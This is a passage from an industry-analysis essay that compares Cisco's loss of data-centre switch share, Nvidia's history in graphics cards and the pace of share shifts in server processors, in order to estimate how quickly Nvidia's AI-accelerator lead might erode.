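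Google began building its own switches in 2005. Amin Vahdat, who later introduced the eighth-generation TPUs, wrote in 2015 that Google had been unable to buy, at any price, a data-centre network as large and fast as it needed. Its engineers connected large numbers of simple switches, built around chips that anyone could buy, and wrote software to run them as one network. Amazon also built its own equipment. Facebook published a switch design in 2014, and Microsoft released its switch software for others to use in 2016.

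Customers that didn't want to build switches could buy them from Arista, which sold its first in 2008. Arista used chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and made its commands very similar to Cisco's so that engineers needed little retraining. Cisco sued in 2014. A jury rejected its claim over the commands in 2016, and Arista paid $400 million in 2018 to settle the rest of the dispute. AMD took the same approach when it copied CUDA's function names in ROCm. The approach worked better for Arista because network engineers mainly needed familiar commands, while AI developers also need the speed that comes from tuned kernels.

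The research firm Crehan put Cisco's share of fast data-centre switches at roughly three-quarters in 2012, and it fell to about half by the end of the decade. Cisco's advantage in data centres had lasted about 15 years. The largest buyers' needs changed first, as they wanted simple switches in huge numbers and had little use for most of Cisco's features. Imitation by rivals then helped to end the advantage.

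Cisco's gross margin held up, at 61 per cent in its 2012 financial year and 65 per cent in 2025. Companies that had trained their staff on Cisco equipment kept buying it at high prices, which fits Klemperer's fat-cat effect. But Cisco's revenue grew by only about a quarter over those 13 years, from $46 billion to $57 billion, while the cloud companies multiplied in size.

Nvidia closely resembles Cisco in who its buyers are and in its steady margin. But hyperscalers provide about half of Nvidia's sales, whereas cloud companies provided a small part of Cisco's, so the same defection would cost Nvidia far more. Replacing Nvidia would also be harder. Google could buy a switch chip off the shelf, but nobody sells a ready-made accelerator chip that would let a newcomer match Nvidia merely by adding software. AI developers also want more performance than any vendor can supply, while Cisco's cloud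 customers wanted something simpler than Cisco sold.

After Arista's success, AI clusters again changed what buyers needed, and as a result Nvidia was one of the largest sellers of Ethernet switches for data centres by 2025.

### Leaders that lasted

Business histories favour dramatic falls, so choosing famous cases makes decline look more common than it is. Choosing companies that led for a decade makes it look less common, because most early leads end before anyone thinks of them as dominance. Because of these biases, three cases can't show how likely a leader is to last, but they can show what tends to happen under particular conditions. Comparing them with a leader that lasted is a useful check.

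Nvidia's win over 3dfx in PC graphics cards is the most relevant precedent and the clearest case of a fast release schedule beating a rival. In the late 1990s, Nvidia released a new chip about every six months, while 3dfx, then the leading maker, took much longer and missed its release dates. Nvidia bought what was left of 3dfx at the end of 2000.

Nvidia's fast release schedule didn't stop ATI, a Canadian company that AMD later bought, from catching up. ATI was releasing chips about as quickly, and in 2002 it took the performance lead while Nvidia's next chip was late. For several years the two had fairly similar sales. Nvidia pulled away again over the following decade, and Jon Peddie Research put its share of graphics cards at 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. By then Nvidia was releasing a new generation only about every two years. Its share peaked when its schedule was slowest,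 so something other than speed must have protected it, such as its software, its larger research budget or AMD's decision to spend its money elsewhere.

In both long-lasting cases, IBM in mainframes and Nvidia in graphics cards, the company has sold to many customers who can't design the product themselves. Cisco also did best with such customers. Nvidia's accelerator business depends much more on a few very large buyers, so its record in graphics is a better guide to how it might do with enterprises and smaller cloud firms than with Google or Amazon.

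### How fast share moves

A second supplier becomes credible when large buyers trust it with important work, and earning that trust usually takes longer than launching a product. The table gives rough rates of share loss from about the time a serious alternative was on sale. The last row uses Nvidia's share of the combined revenue of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD.

| Market | Period | Share lost by the leader | Points a year |
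|---|---|---|---|
| Server processors, Intel to Opteron | 2003–2006 | About 20 points | 7 |
| Server processors, Intel to EPYC | 2017–2026 | 35 points | 4 |
| Data-centre switches, Cisco | 2012–2019 | About 25 points | 3 to 4 |
| AI accelerators, Nvidia | Year to October 2026 | About 5 points | 5 |

Market share moved slowly in these cases, even after the leader had lost its technical advantage. Opteron gained share fastest because it could run 64-bit software and still run older programs well, which Intel's server chips couldn't do at first. Intel added the feature within about a year and later won back nearly all the share it had lost. A rapid gain from a single missing feature may be easier to reverse than a slow one that follows years of testing.

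If Nvidia lost 5 points of revenue share a year, its share would take about six years to fall from 81 per cent to 50 per cent. Its sales could keep growing during that time, as Intel's have. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that total shipments of server processors rose 20 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Intel must therefore have shipped about 7 per cent more server chips, even though it lost more than 7 points of share over that year. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's data-centre revenue grew by a record 59 per cent in the second quarter.

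Market share in accelerators could shift faster than in these precedents because there are so few buyers. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD sell about $530 billion of AI hardware a year, so one percentage point of share is worth a little over $5 billion. At the price Fortune put on Meta's agreement, a gigawatt of AMD systems would cost nearly $17 billion, equal to about 3 points of share. AMD took nearly two and a half years after EPYC's launch to gain that much in server processors. A single order from one AI developer could now shift as much, if the supplier had enough memory and packaging to fill it.
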